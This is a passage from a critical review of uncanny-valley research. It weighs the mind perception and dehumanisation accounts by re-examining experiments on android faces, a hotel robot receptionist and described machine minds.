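In the first experiment, Gray and Wegner recruited 120 people at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, the University of Hertfordshire's robot with a human-like face. Half saw it from the front, and the others saw it from behind, where only the wiring and electrical parts showed. Participants then rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). They also rated the robot's capacity for experience (whether it could feel pain and fear) and for agency (whether it could plan and control itself).

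People felt more unease when they saw the robot's face than when they saw its wiring (1.77 against 1.32, a gap of about 0.65 standard deviations). They also attributed more experience to the robot when they saw its face (1.71 against 1.30), but about the same agency (1.87 against 2.00). Ratings of experience predicted unease, but ratings of agency did not. A mediation test, which checks whether one thing affects another by way of a third, supported the idea that the face caused unease partly by suggesting that the robot had feelings (Z = 2.28).

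This is thin evidence for the account. The two groups saw the robot from opposite sides, so the face was not the only difference between the videos, and the experimenters knew which video each person was getting. Mediation tests on ratings can't settle the direction of cause, because people whom the face had already disturbed may have been readier to imagine fear in it. On a scale where 1 means "not at all", an average of 1.71 means that most people denied that Kaspar could feel anything, and few of them were much disturbed. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review, counts the paper as weak evidence about the valley itself because Gray and Wegner used a single robot, which isn't enough to show a dip.

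The second experiment used no face. Forty-five people read about "the Delta-Cray supercomputer". One group read that it was simply a very powerful computer, another that it could plan ahead and control itself, and a third that it could feel some form of hunger, fear and other emotions. In the third experiment, 44 people saw a picture of a man and read that he was normal, that he could not plan or make goals, or that he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear. The table gives the average unease, out of 5.

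| Who or what people read about | Ordinary | Agency changed | Experience changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, given the capacity | 1.22 | 1.36 | 3.27 |
| Man, deprived of the capacity | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.88 |

Both results match the formula. Changing the description of experience made the computer and the man unnerving, while changing the description of agency had no reliable effect on either. For the computer, the description accounted for 83% of the variation in unease, which is unusually high for psychology. For the man, the paper reports 49%, but the accompanying test statistic (F = 6.50) implies 24%. The printed figure is the square root of the correct one.

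Threat might explain the pattern in both experiments as well as mismatch does. Hunger and fear are unpleasant, and participants might reasonably have worried about what a hungry, frightened supercomputer would do. A man who feels no pain or fear may seem dangerous, while one who can't make plans seems only in need of help. Gray and Wegner did not include a computer that felt only contentment, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

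In a small side survey, Gray and Wegner asked 28 people online how well words such as "hunger" and "self-control" describe typical computers and typical humans. The words fitted humans far better (7.20 against 1.26 on an 11-point scale), but the gap was no wider for feeling than for planning. So when asked directly, people did not single out experience as what machines lack. Gray and Wegner respond that people's deeper emotional expectations differ from their explicit opinions about the mind, and centre on experience. That may be right, but their evidence for these expectations is the unease that the expectations are supposed to explain.

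Gray and Wegner wrote that several factors seem to drive the uncanny valley, including odd facial features and the avoidance of threats. They added that monkeys' reactions to near-real monkey faces suggest that perceiving a mind is not always involved.

### Telling people that robots feel nothing

If seeing feelings in a robot causes unease, talking people out of it should help. Yam, Bigman and Gray (2021), in *Reducing the uncanny valley by dehumanizing humanoid robots*, tested this in three studies. By dehumanising they meant persuading people to see the robot as a mere machine without feelings. (Whether that word suits a thing that was never human is debatable, as they admit.)

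In the first study, which was correlational, 299 Americans watched the Kaspar clip and rated the robot. Those with a stronger general tendency to dehumanise other people felt less unease (β = −0.20) and attributed slightly less experience to the robot. The questionnaire fits the theory badly, because Yam and colleagues were interested in people who liken others to machines, but the sample item they give is "Some people deserve to be treated like animals."

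The second study was a preregistered experiment with 782 Americans. Before watching the video, half read a short statement that robots cannot feel love, pain or pleasure, are not conscious, and are "merely a collection of cold silicon circuits". The others went straight to the video. The video showed Kaspar either with its face or with a mechanical appearance.

The third took place at the Henn na Hotel in Japan, where robots handle most of the work in over 200 rooms and only 11 people work full time. Over four days, 349 Japanese guests checked in with either a humanoid or a non-humanoid robot receptionist. A research assistant greeted them first, and gave half of them much the same message about robots having no feelings. The table shows ratings out of 7. (For unease at the non-humanoid robots, the figures follow from the averages that Yam and colleagues report.)

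| Study and robot | Unease, no message | Unease, message | Experience, no message | Experience, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, human-like face | 2.90 | 2.27 | 2.39 | 1.58 |
| Online, mechanical look | 1.84 | 1.75 | 1.86 | 1.46 |
| Hotel, humanoid | 3.93 | 3.14 | 2.84 | 2.12 |
| Hotel, non-humanoid | 3.03 | 3.10 | 1.77 | 1.70 |

In both experiments the message made the human-like robot less unnerving, made no reliable difference to unease at the other robot, and did not affect ratings of agency. It also didn't reduce the hotel guests' satisfaction. This is better evidence than the first Kaspar study because Yam and colleagues changed what people believed about the robot without changing its appearance. The online study also repeated the earlier comparison between two views of Kaspar with about seven times as many people, who again felt more unease and attributed more experience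 to the robot when its face was visible.

The main worry is that participants guessed what the researchers wanted. Someone who has just read that robots are cold circuits may feel silly admitting that one creeps them out. Yam and colleagues concede that the message was heavy-handed and suggest leaving some time between it and the ratings. They also accept that the message may have worked in another way, for example by making it clearer which category the robot belonged to.

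The drop in perceived experience seems to explain only part of the drop in unease. In the online study, each extra point of perceived experience was associated with about a quarter of a point more unease. The message lowered perceived experience by 0.81, which should have lowered unease by about 0.2, but unease fell by 0.63. By the same calculation, perceived experience accounts for about a third of the fall in the hotel. Either the rating scales miss much of what people sense in a robot, or the message mostly reassured people for reasons that have little to do with feelings.

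### Machines that only have a mind on paper

Several researchers have described a machine's mind in words, as Gray and Wegner did with their supercomputer. *The uncanny of mind in a machine* (Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, 2020) reports four such experiments, all run online. A robot that could feel was eerier than one that could plan and control itself, as Gray and Wegner's account predicts. But the planning robot was eerier than one presented as a tool, so agency also added to the unease. Gray and Wegner could easily have missed a modest effect of agency, because only about 15 people read each description of the supercomputer.

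The largest of these tests is in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* (Grundke, Appel and Stein, 2024), which reports two preregistered experiments with 391 German speakers and 617 Americans. Everyone read about a robot called Ellix, which has arms, hands and over 100 sensors. In one version, Ellix only follows instructions. In the other, it has self-control, morality and memory, plans ahead, and feels hunger, fear, pain and pleasure that are real to it, not simulated.

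Participants in both countries rated the Ellix with a mind as eerier than the one without, at 3.38 against 1.91 out of 7 in the German sample (d = 0.98) and 3.78 against 2.40 in the American one (d = 0.74). These effects are large but far smaller than the supercomputer's, where the gap was more than four standard deviations. The small original study probably overstated the size of the effect but got its direction right. The design can't show whether thinking or feeling caused the unease, because Ellix had either both or neither.

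Grundke and colleagues reported that people with negative attitudes towards robots in general found Ellix especially eerie when it was described as having a mind, while people who enjoy dealing with technology were less bothered. Prior attitudes towards robots mattered at least as much as whether Ellix was described as able to feel. In the German sample, attitudes and the difference between the two descriptions each explained 20% of the variation in eeriness. In the American sample, attitudes explained 28% and the descriptions 12%.

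Religious belief gave mixed results, and a general tendency to anthropomorphise had no reliable effect. Yam and colleagues, however, had found that people who anthropomorphise more also felt slightly more unease at Kaspar (β = 0.13). The formula is compatible with both results, which is a weakness. Someone who readily sees feelings in things will see more in a robot but may also expect more, so the difference between the two could be larger or smaller.

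Jan-Philipp Stein, one of the three researchers, had run an earlier experiment with a colleague, Ohler, that separated belief from appearance more neatly. Participants saw the same virtual reality scene, in which two characters talked and showed feelings such as frustration and sympathy, but were told different things about what controlled the characters. According to ZME Science's *Uncanny valley of the mind*, people found the scene eerier when they believed that two computers were interacting on their own than when they believed that humans or a script controlled the behaviour. Stein and Ohler proposed that such machines threaten the idea that humans are special. This differs a little from Gray and Wegner's explanation, because a threat to people's status can upset them even when it violates no expectation.

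In an earlier paper, *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots*, Grundke, Stein and Appel were less sure that the described mind was responsible. They first gave 559 people descriptions of a robot's mind along with a video in which the robot was or wasn't physically harmed, then showed 396 people videos that varied both the robot's mind and the harm. Harm made people feel empathy, which made the robot more likable, but it also had a separate negative effect. They concluded that the effect they had called an uncanny valley of mind might come from the robot's human-like imperfection rather than from what people read about its mind.

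These experiments show that many people dislike the idea of a machine that feels. It is less clear how much this dislike contributes to the unease people feel at an android's face. A reader who is told that a robot really feels pain can simply accept it, whereas someone looking at an android has to form that impression for themselves, usually despite knowing that it is a machine.

### A healthcare robot with three faces

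Wegner also worked on an experiment whose results counted against the account. In *Robots with Display Screens* (Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues, 2013), 30 people in Auckland each met the same wheeled robot three times. Each time, it rolled into the room, greeted them, helped them take their blood pressure and told them the result. Its screen showed an animated human-like face, the same face with silver skin and blank holes for eyes, or just the words "healthcare robot". Everyone met all three versions, in an order that varied between people.

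On average, participants rated the robot with the human-like face highest for both agency and experience, followed by the one with the silver face and then the one with no face. The difference between the two faces was not statistically reliable for either rating. But participants rated the silver face as eerier, at 54 out of 100 against 40 for the human-like one. If seeing feelings in a robot made it eerie, the human-like face should have been the eerier one. Participants also rated the human-like robot as the most amiable, and 18 of the 30 liked it best, while only three chose the silver one.

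Eeriness was not reliably related to perceived experience for either face (r = −0.004 for silver and −0.21 for human-like). But at least for the human-like robot, the eerier its face seemed, the less amiable (−0.54), sociable (−0.52) and trustworthy (−0.51) people thought its personality was. One participant wrote that the silver face was human-like enough for the silver to become creepy.

Broadbent and colleagues take this to mean that a lack of sociability and amiability matters more to the uncanny valley than perceived experience does. The correlations don't adequately support that conclusion. With 30 people, only correlations stronger than about 0.36 are statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate link with experience. Participants also rated different things, the mind of the robot and the eeriness of its face. And the human-like version scored only 49 out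 of 100 for human likeness, so it may not have been human enough to be uncanny. At least for a robot of this kind, the study does rule out the simple version of the account, in which more attributed feeling always means more unease.

Gray and Wegner's supporters could argue that the silver face was the mismatched one, since its shape suggested a person while its skin and eyes suggested an object. Broadbent and colleagues also consider this. But this explanation attributes the unease to how badly the cues conflict rather than to how much feeling people see, and a conflict between skin and shape can disturb people whether or not it makes them think about feelings.

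### Pets, gods and cartoon characters

People attribute minds to many non-human things without discomfort. Dog owners are sure that their dogs feel joy and fear, believers pray to gods who know what they are thinking, and children cry over cartoon animals. In Gray, Gray and Wegner's original survey, people liked characters more when they attributed more agency or experience to them. So seeing a mind in something non-human can't be unsettling by itself.

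On this account, unease comes from the gap between the experience people see in something and the experience they expect it to have. For a dog there is hardly any gap, because people expect dogs to feel. God is not a machine, and the survey's respondents credited God with little experience anyway. A cartoon character has feelings within a story, and the viewer doesn't have to believe that the drawing feels anything. Gray and Wegner make a similar distinction about cars. People say that a car is upset without meaning it literally, and they would be unnerved if it really were.

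The reply works, but it makes the account depend entirely on what people expect of each kind of thing, so researchers need to measure those expectations separately from the unease. Gray and Wegner's side survey did this, but it didn't find the expectation they needed. If researchers instead infer from people's unease at perceiving feelings that they had expected none, no result could count against the account.

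One good test would be to ask people how firmly they believe that only living things can feel, and then show them an android. If seeing feelings in a machine causes unease, the firmest believers should be the most disturbed. Ratajczyk's doctoral dissertation comes close to this test, reporting that beliefs about human uniqueness influence how eerie people find human-like agents, especially uncanny ones. This suggests that expectations about humans play some role, but it doesn't show that feelings are what people consider unique.

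The toy robots on the first slope of Mori's curve are harder for this account to explain than the pets. People like them better than robots without faces, but if a face suggests feelings, these toys should already create a mismatch and cause unease. The account needs to add either that a simple face suggests too little feeling to matter, or that some other source of liking outweighs the mismatch. Gray and Wegner's experiments support neither addition. The account more easily explains the far side of the valley, where an android that passes for a person leads people to expect feelings, so the mismatch disappears.

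### How much of the unease comes from the mind

Karl MacDorman has read Mori's *shinwakan* as a meeting of minds, but he holds that attributing a mind to a machine contributes to the uncanny valley without being its main cause. He tested this account in 2024 with an experiment and a meta-regression, which measures whether the size of an effect across many experiments changes with some feature of those experiments. Grundke and colleagues cite this work and two earlier papers as suggesting that a machine's appearance may predict people's aversion better than the mind they see in it.

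Data from researchers who favour the mind perception account suggest that perceived feelings explain only part of the unease. Among Yam and colleagues' online participants who read no message, the human-like view of Kaspar caused 1.06 points more unease than the mechanical one. Their mediation analysis attributes 0.14 of those points, or about 13%, to perceived experience. In the hotel, the figures are 0.40 out of 0.90, or about 44%. A rough calculation from the averages in the first Kaspar study gives about a third. The share varies widely but is less than half in all three.

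The participants who did read the message provide a more direct test of the account. They attributed almost the same experience to both views of Kaspar (1.58 and 1.46), so the account predicts almost the same unease. Yet the face caused about half a point more unease (2.27 against 1.75). Something about its look disturbed people who saw few or no feelings in it. Ratajczyk similarly found that appearance mainly determined how eerie an agent was, while the fit between its appearance and its apparent mind affected how likable it was and how realistic its behaviour seemed.

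A defender of Gray and Wegner can fairly object that questionnaires underestimate the role of perceived mind. Few people will tick a box saying that a robot feels pain, even if its face briefly gives them that impression. In *It feels, therefore it is*, Koban and Banks (2023) distinguish noticing mental capacities in a robot from openly saying that it has a mind. Across six earlier studies with 967 participants, they found only a moderate link between seeing emotional capacity in a robot and saying that it has a mind. Neither measure captures a half-second impression that the viewer then rejects. If such impressions cause the unease, the 13% and 44% figures are too low.

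Such impressions would also make this account harder to distinguish from its closest rival, the dehumanisation account, which predicts that viewers attribute less mind to an android the longer they look at it. Wang et al. (2020) tested that prediction. The hotel experiment seems to count against the dehumanisation account, since denying the robot feelings made people more comfortable. But Yam and colleagues gave their message before the guests met the robot, so guests who believed it may never have attributed any feelings to the robot that they could later withdraw.

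## The dehumanisation account: a mind granted, then withdrawn

Gray and Wegner trace the unease to the feelings people attribute to a machine. In a 2015 review of explanations for the uncanny valley, Shensheng Wang, Scott Lilienfeld and Philippe Rochat proposed nearly the reverse, that people feel uneasy because they stop seeing a mind in the machine. They called this the dehumanisation hypothesis.

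The hypothesis describes a quick sequence. Someone looking at an android detects a face in about a tenth of a second. Because people readily attribute minds to things that look human, the viewer takes the android for a person. The viewer then notices something mechanical about it and sees it as less human, which feels eerie. Wang, Cheong and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception* that viewers see less of a mind in the android than they did at first, but may still see some.

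Put in the same form as Gray and Wegner's idea, the hypothesis is roughly this:

unease grows with ( animacy at first sight − animacy on a closer look )

A factory robot looks lifeless from the start and a living person goes on looking alive, so the difference is close to zero for both. Only something that people mistake for a person can lose much. This accounts for pets and toy robots, which were a problem for Gray and Wegner, because nobody mistakes them for human beings. According to Emory Magazine's *Uncanny Robots*, harmless cases such as naming a car led Wang to suspect that something more than anthropomorphism happens with androids. The hypothesis also includes the order of events, which Robertson found missing from Mori's graph.

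### Whether a machine can be dehumanised

The term "dehumanisation" comes from research on how people treat other people, such as immigrants, criminals and the mentally ill. The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguished two forms of dehumanisation, which Vaes, Dapor and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Process Account of Dehumanization*. The animalistic form likens people to animals and denies them qualities that only humans have, such as civility, rationality and moral sensibility. The mechanistic form likens them to objects or machines and denies them warmth, emotion, agency and depth.

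An android fits the mechanistic form better. Somebody who realises that an android isn't human concludes that it is a device, not that it is uncivilised. The fit isn't perfect, because Haslam's list includes agency, while people in Gray and Wegner's experiments were fairly comfortable with a machine that could plan.

A larger difference is that a guard who treats a prisoner as an object is wrong about the prisoner, whereas a viewer who concludes that an android is a machine is right and was mistaken only at first. One could describe the viewer's change of mind as correcting an error, like realising that the man in a dark hallway is a coat on a hook. The word "dehumanisation" would then add only a suggestion of wrongdoing.

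Vaes and colleagues offer a way to decide whether the word "dehumanisation" applies. They start from a paradox raised by critics, that people can only deny humanity to someone they have already recognised as human. To resolve it, they divide the perception of minds into two phases. The viewer first detects whether a mind might be present at all, which is a yes-or-no judgement. If so, the viewer attributes more or less mind to it, depending on how it looks and what the viewer knows and wants. People can deny a mind only in this second phase, and so only to something they have already detected as possibly having one.

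On this view, viewers can dehumanise an android only if they first took it for something with a mind, whether or not it had one. If they saw it as a machine from the beginning, they had no attribution of mind to withdraw.

Wang later used the word "dehumanised" more loosely. In the doctoral dissertation *Dimensions of mind perception in faces*, Wang (2019) found that people automatically attribute lesser minds to artificial faces and dogs' faces than to human ones, and applied the word to both. Two of the four studies used the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair pictures with words. The shortfall differed between agency and experience, and between artificial faces and dogs' faces. But people can attribute less mind to a dog than to a person without having withdrawn any, and only the claim that mind is withdrawn distinguishes the dehumanisation hypothesis from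 its rivals.

The dissertation also tested whether beliefs about a person's mind change how people see the face. Participants who believed that a person lacked agency or experience had a lower threshold for detecting a mind in faces. If "lower" has its usual meaning, they saw minds more readily. This is odd, because one would expect people to need stronger signs of life from someone they believe lacks these capacities.

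### Opposite predictions about viewing time

Wang and colleagues tested the dehumanisation hypothesis against Gray and Wegner's by looking at how an android's perceived animacy changes with viewing time, since the two hypotheses predict different results. If viewers first take the android for a person, animacy should start high and fall once they begin to tell living faces from lifeless ones, which Wheatley's recordings suggested happens around 400 milliseconds. If they first see a lifeless object and gradually come to see a mind in it, animacy should rise. Both hypotheses predict that ratings of real people and mechanical-looking robots should stay level.

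Gray and Wegner never made the second prediction. Wang and colleagues call it an implicit assumption of the mind perception account, but it isn't clear that the account needs it. Gray and Wegner's participants gave their ratings only once. The account requires that a face seem to feel and that the viewer believe machines can't, and both could be true from the first instant. The viewer might even start to discount the apparent feelings while still disturbed by them, and then ratings would fall. A rise would have counted against the dehumanisation hypothesis, but a fall counts much less against Gray and Wegner's account.

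The experiments also measured how alive a face looked, not whether it seemed to have a mind. The two judgements often agree, but Bowling and Banissy's results showed that looking alive and seeming able to feel pain do not always go together. The difference matters because Gray and Wegner's account is about the ability to feel.

### Android faces at three exposure times

For their first study, Wang and colleagues collected 57 colour photographs of faces: 19 of humans, 25 of androids and 13 of mechanical-looking robots. Fifty-eight students at Emory University rated how alive each face looked, from 1 ("not alive") to 6 ("alive"). They saw all the faces in random order, first for 100 milliseconds each, then for 500, then for 1,000. They had no time limit for answering. The table gives the average ratings.

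| Type of face | 100 ms | 500 ms | 1,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.07 | 4.90 | 4.93 |
| Android | 3.14 | 2.44 | 2.37 |
| Mechanical-looking robot | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The androids' scores fell by 0.77 points, and 0.70 points of that drop (1.11 standard deviations) came between 100 and 500 milliseconds. The change between 500 and 1,000 milliseconds was too small to be reliable, as were the changes for the other two types. The result held up in a second analysis that allowed for differences between individual pictures and students. Wang and colleagues conclude that people first attribute a mind to an android and then deny it one.

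The mechanical robots are a weak comparison because their scores started at 1.13 on a scale with a minimum of 1, leaving almost no room to fall. Human faces are a better comparison because their scores had plenty of room to fall but barely did.

#### How high the first impression was

The 2015 review predicted that an android would at first look nearly as alive as a person, but at 100 milliseconds the androids averaged 3.14 and the humans 5.07 on a scale from 1 to 6. The androids' rating was about halfway between those of the mechanical robots and the humans, and by 1,000 milliseconds it had dropped to about a third of the way from the robots to the humans. Even the first rating was slightly on the "not alive" side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5.

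Viewers' initial uncertainty matters more than the size of the fall, because the hypothesis is about a viewer who believes a person is there and then finds out otherwise. Here the typical viewer was unsure at a tenth of a second and became somewhat more sceptical afterwards.

However, the average would also be near 3 if a few androids fooled almost everybody and others fooled nobody, and the 25 androids probably did vary in quality. Some students may also have been wholly taken in by a particular face when others were not. Wang and colleagues report averages for each type of face and not for each android, so their results don't rule out either possibility. The ratings for individual faces would settle the question, because the hypothesis predicts that the androids with the highest first ratings and the steepest falls are also the eeriest.

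One could also argue that viewers do take every android for a person, but only for a few hundredths of a second, so the impression is gone before they choose a rating. The hypothesis could then still be true, but rating scales could not test it.

#### The third look at the same face

Longer exposure always went together with greater familiarity. By the time the students saw an android for 500 milliseconds, they had already seen and rated it once, and at 1,000 milliseconds they were seeing it for the third time. Wang and colleagues fixed the order because a student who had looked at a face for a full second might remember it when it later appeared for a tenth of a second. This is a sensible worry, but the fixed order makes it hard to tell whether a change in ratings came from longer exposure or from familiarity.

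A student may well have recognised some androids the second time, or learned from the first round that many of the faces belonged to robots and started looking for them. Either would lower the ratings of androids but not those of humans, since seeing a human face again only confirms that it is human. Learning across the three rounds would therefore produce the same pattern of ratings as dehumanisation within half a second.

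The researchers could have separated the effects of viewing time and repeated exposure by splitting the faces into three sets and showing each student each face once, with the exposure times rotated between students. Or they could have added a group who saw the faces for 100 milliseconds three times. If that group's ratings of androids had also fallen, longer viewing could not have explained the fall. Wang and colleagues list repeated exposure among their limitations, but as something that might distort judgements of uncanniness, not as a possible cause of the fall in animacy.

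Another reason to doubt that the ratings track a change of mind within a single look is that the time a picture stays on the screen differs from the time the brain spends processing it.

### Taking away the detail

In the second study, Wang and colleagues tried to interfere with the moment when viewers withdraw the mind they had attributed to a face. They separated the coarse information in each image, which consists of broad patches of light and dark, as in a badly focused picture, from the fine information, which consists of edges and textures, as in a pencil sketch. The two differ in spatial frequency, the number of times light and dark alternate across the width of the face. The coarse version kept everything below 8 alternations, and the fine version kept everything above 32.

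They reasoned that viewers need detail to discover that an android is not alive. If viewers see the intact picture for the first 100 milliseconds, they can detect the face and take it for a person. If the researchers then remove part of the information, viewers should have more trouble noticing that the face is not alive, so its perceived animacy should fall less and it should seem less eerie. The researchers expected the loss of fine detail to have the stronger effect.

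Two groups of 22 students rated the faces, now in black and white and matched for brightness. Each group did both a control task and a filtered task. In the control task the faces stayed intact. In the filtered task they were intact for 100 milliseconds, and for the remaining 400 or 900 milliseconds one group saw the fine version and the other saw the coarse version. In each task the students rated animacy at the three exposure times, in the same order as before. They then saw every face again for 1,000 milliseconds and rated how uncanny it made them feel, from 1 to 6. The table gives the results for androids.

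| Group and version | Alive, 100 ms | Alive, 500 ms | Alive, 1,000 ms | Uncanny, 1,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, intact | 3.46 | 2.88 | 2.65 | 4.39 |
| Group 1, fine detail only | 2.69 | 3.03 | 2.97 | 3.99 |
| Group 2, intact | 3.52 | 2.90 | 2.65 | 4.07 |
| Group 2, coarse information only | 2.80 | 3.02 | 3.00 | 3.83 |

With intact faces, animacy fell as it had in the first study, but with filtered faces it didn't fall, and if anything rose a little. Filtered androids were also less uncanny than intact ones, by 0.40 points in one group and 0.24 in the other, and both differences were statistically reliable. Wang and colleagues take this as further support for the dehumanisation account, since filtering prevented the fall in animacy and reduced the unease.

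#### Two ratings of an identical picture

The first column of the table undermines this reading. At 100 milliseconds the filter had not yet started, so the students saw the same pictures in both versions. Yet they rated the androids in the filtered version 0.77 points less alive in one group and 0.72 in the other. Those are the largest gaps between the two versions in the table. At the longer exposure times, where the pictures did differ, the gaps were between 0.12 and 0.35.

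The fall "vanished" mostly because the ratings started lower. If the identical pictures had received the same rating both times, the filtered androids would have dropped by about half a point, compared with 0.81 and 0.87 for the intact ones. The filter would have reduced the fall by about 40% but not removed it.

The low start is most likely due to the order of the two versions. Wang and colleagues write that the students did them "in succession" and mention no group that did them in the reverse order. If everyone did the intact version first, they had already seen each android four times, for 2.6 seconds in total, and knew which faces were robots before the filtered version began.

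If so, the study also happens to test the repetition problem. Had the short exposure itself made androids look alive, ratings should have risen again when the students returned to 100 milliseconds. Instead, they stayed about the same. In the first group, the androids averaged 2.65 at the end of the intact version and 2.69 at the start of the filtered one, and in the second group 2.65 and 2.80. Students who already knew the faces rated them about as alive after a tenth of a second as after a whole one. I would not call this proof, because the paper doesn't state the order and I am inferring it, but if the researchers had balanced the order, two sets of ratings for the same pictures should have come out roughly equal.

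The two filters also gave almost the same result, although they removed opposite kinds of information. Fine detail was predicted to matter more, but removing it had, if anything, the smaller effect on uncanniness. Wang and colleagues suggest that coarse information may help viewers too, since earlier work links it to configural processing. They may be right, but both filters certainly degraded the picture, and both filtered versions apparently came second. Viewers who can't see a face clearly may choose a number nearer the middle of the scale, which would explain why ratings of the filtered androids rose slightly towards 3.

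In this experiment's published averages, the filtered androids looked slightly more alive than the intact ones at both 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, as the hypothesis requires. Emory Magazine reported that removing details made the androids look less uncanny, but wrongly added that it also made them look less alive.

#### One rating of uncanniness

The drop in uncanniness has the same weakness. The students were probably seeing each filtered face for the eighth time when they rated its uncanniness, and strong reactions tend to weaken with repetition, as Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2015) note in *Persistence of the uncanny valley*.

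Wang and colleagues considered a different objection, that filtering merely made the faces look less human. They argue that this should have affected all three types of face, but filtering did not reliably change the uncanniness of humans or mechanical robots. This check only partly answers the repetition problem, because repetition weakens strong reactions most, and the strong reactions were to androids. In the group that saw only fine detail, human faces became a little more uncanny when filtered (p = 0.06), so the filter may have had an effect of its own that varied with the type of face.

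A larger gap is that nobody rated uncanniness at 100 or 500 milliseconds. Under the hypothesis, a face should become eerier as its animacy falls and the viewer withdraws the mind, but a single rating at 1,000 milliseconds can't show whether this happens. Yam, Gong and Xu (2024), in *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect*, found much the same effect after 50 milliseconds as after three seconds, which fits poorly with a theory in which unease takes time to develop.

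The researchers also did not test whether the faces that lost the most animacy were the eeriest, although they had both ratings for each android. Their evidence links the two only at the level of whole conditions. In the filtered version, androids looked slightly more alive after a second and felt slightly less uncanny. This would be expected if withdrawal causes unease, but also if people simply find a face less eerie when its flaws are hidden.

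### Other evidence on the first moments

Balas and Auen avoided order effects by randomising the order of their viewing times. The point at which participants judged a face to be human rather than a doll did not shift with longer viewing, which makes it unlikely that they first granted the faces a mind and then withdrew it.

Their experiment has the opposite weakness, though. Each student saw each picture 48 times, over 2,112 trials. If people do briefly take a lifelike doll for a person, they would do so when it is new to them, and averaging over 48 showings would hide the effect.

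Brain recordings don't rely on people's numerical ratings. Vaes and colleagues describe four studies that used them, in which volunteers saw a series of human faces with an occasional doll-like face (70% doll, 30% human) and classified each as human or avatar. The researchers measured the N170, a brain response they expected to reflect the detection of a mind, and the P300, a positive wave between about 250 and 500 milliseconds that is larger the more a rare picture stands out from the common ones.

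The N170 already differed between human and doll faces, regardless of the faces' orientation or group. The P300 depended on the viewer's relation to the face. In almost all the studies, doll-like faces stood out less among members of another group than among the viewer's own, as if the viewer's brain processed outsiders a little more like dolls. That supports an early detection followed by a later judgement that can go up or down.

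If the brain can separate a doll-like face from a human one at 170 milliseconds, the viewer may not need several hundred milliseconds to recognise a replica, which would give less support to the dehumanisation hypothesis about androids. Wheatley and colleagues found no such early difference between people and dolls, so the evidence conflicts. A blend that is 70% doll is also well past the point where most people see a face as lifeless, and the brain might take longer to react to a good android. The later effect is about denying a mind to people, and nobody has shown that the same wave changes in size as a viewer changes their mind about a machine.

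### Faces that people hesitate over

Before they measured viewing time, Wang and Rochat investigated the same question in three studies of 89 faces, reported in *Human Perception of Animacy in Light of the Uncanny Valley Phenomenon* (2017) and in more detail in Wang's master's thesis (2014). Sixty-two people rated how real the faces were and what feelings they aroused. When the faces were sorted into ten groups by realism, those in the middle were rated the most disgusting, and eeriness followed a similar pattern.

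Another 62 people took part in a looming task, an indirect measure of threat. A face grew on the screen for one second as if approaching, then vanished, and participants pressed a key when they thought it would have hit them. Earlier research had found that people expect frightening things to arrive sooner. Participants judged that faces of intermediate realism would arrive sooner than more or less realistic ones. Wang and Rochat suggest that the uncanny feeling may warn people about things that cross the boundary between animate and inanimate. The thesis contains a more cautious interpretation, in which other emotions could have produced the result.

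In the third study, 36 students sorted the faces as "real" or "unreal" as quickly as they could. All of them agreed that 18 faces were real and 7 unreal. They took longest to sort the faces on which they did not reach a reliable majority, and people in the first study had found these same faces the most eerie, disgusting and threatening.

The in-between faces were rated about as realistic as the real ones but seemed even less alive than the plainly unreal ones, which appears to strongly support the dehumanisation hypothesis. Wang compared this to a finding by Gray and others that people regard patients in a persistent vegetative state as more dead than the dead. People who first take a face for a person's and then change their minds might see it as less alive than a doll they never took for a person.

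The statistics are too fragile to support this. Wang's thesis treats a p-value of 0.067 as no difference in realism between real and in-between faces, but a p-value of 0.052 as a marginal difference in aliveness between unreal and in-between faces. A slightly stricter or looser threshold would change one of these conclusions.

The choice of pictures is a worse problem. Forty of the 89 faces came from a Google Images search for "Uncanny Valley", so people had already labelled them as uncanny. They included androids and wax figures, but also zombies, people with facial paralysis and people who had plastic surgery to look like dolls. A zombie looks dead and disgusting whether or not the viewer's judgement of it changes. Participants in the first study also saw the faces and questions in a fixed order, and Wang acknowledges that the "uncanny" faces didn't overlap much from one study to the next.

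Slow sorting shows hesitation, which Jentsch's theory of doubt predicts and the thesis set out to test. It could also come from a viewer who sees a person, checks and reverses the judgement, but reaction times can't distinguish this from the indecision of a viewer who never granted the face a mind.

### Why losing a mind should feel eerie

Even if viewers do stop attributing a mind to an android, that doesn't explain why the change feels bad. People find out every day that they were wrong about what they saw, and it usually doesn't disturb them. Wang and colleagues admit that it is unclear how withdrawing the mind could cause the feeling, but propose that it does so through disgust.

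Wang and colleagues start from the view that moral emotions evolved to regulate how people deal with one another. On this view, disgust marks someone as a poor social partner and motivates others to keep away. Since people judge humans and human-like machines on a single scale of humanness, dehumanising either might set off the same response, so a viewer who dehumanises an android would feel repelled. They also connect this to the idea that androids look diseased. They propose that the reaction evolved to help people avoid infection, and that its immediate cause is that the viewer stops attributing a mind to the face.

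The research they cite mostly shows that disgust motivates people to avoid and dehumanise others, whereas their hypothesis requires dehumanisation to come first and cause the disgust. The two may reinforce each other, but this finding is not evidence that dehumanisation causes disgust. Applied to androids, it would suggest that something about the face repels viewers, who then see less of a mind in it.

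Dehumanising a person does not reliably produce disgust either. Vaes and colleagues stress that dehumanisation differs from dislike, and that people can dehumanise those they like, as happens with sexualised women. Their examples suggest that dehumanised people often get less attention and empathy. Something similar may happen with machines. In a study they cite, the more mindless adults thought an android was, the less they copied the emotional expression on its face. Indifference is a plausible reaction to discovering that a machine has no mind, and it is almost the opposite of eeriness.

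The experiments couldn't have detected disgust, because the question about uncanniness gave eeriness, unease and repulsion as examples of a single feeling, and nobody can tell which one the students had in mind. The earlier ratings of 89 faces measured disgust separately, and it rose and fell with realism in much the same way as eeriness. But Wang warned that the fixed order of the questions had probably made the answers more alike.

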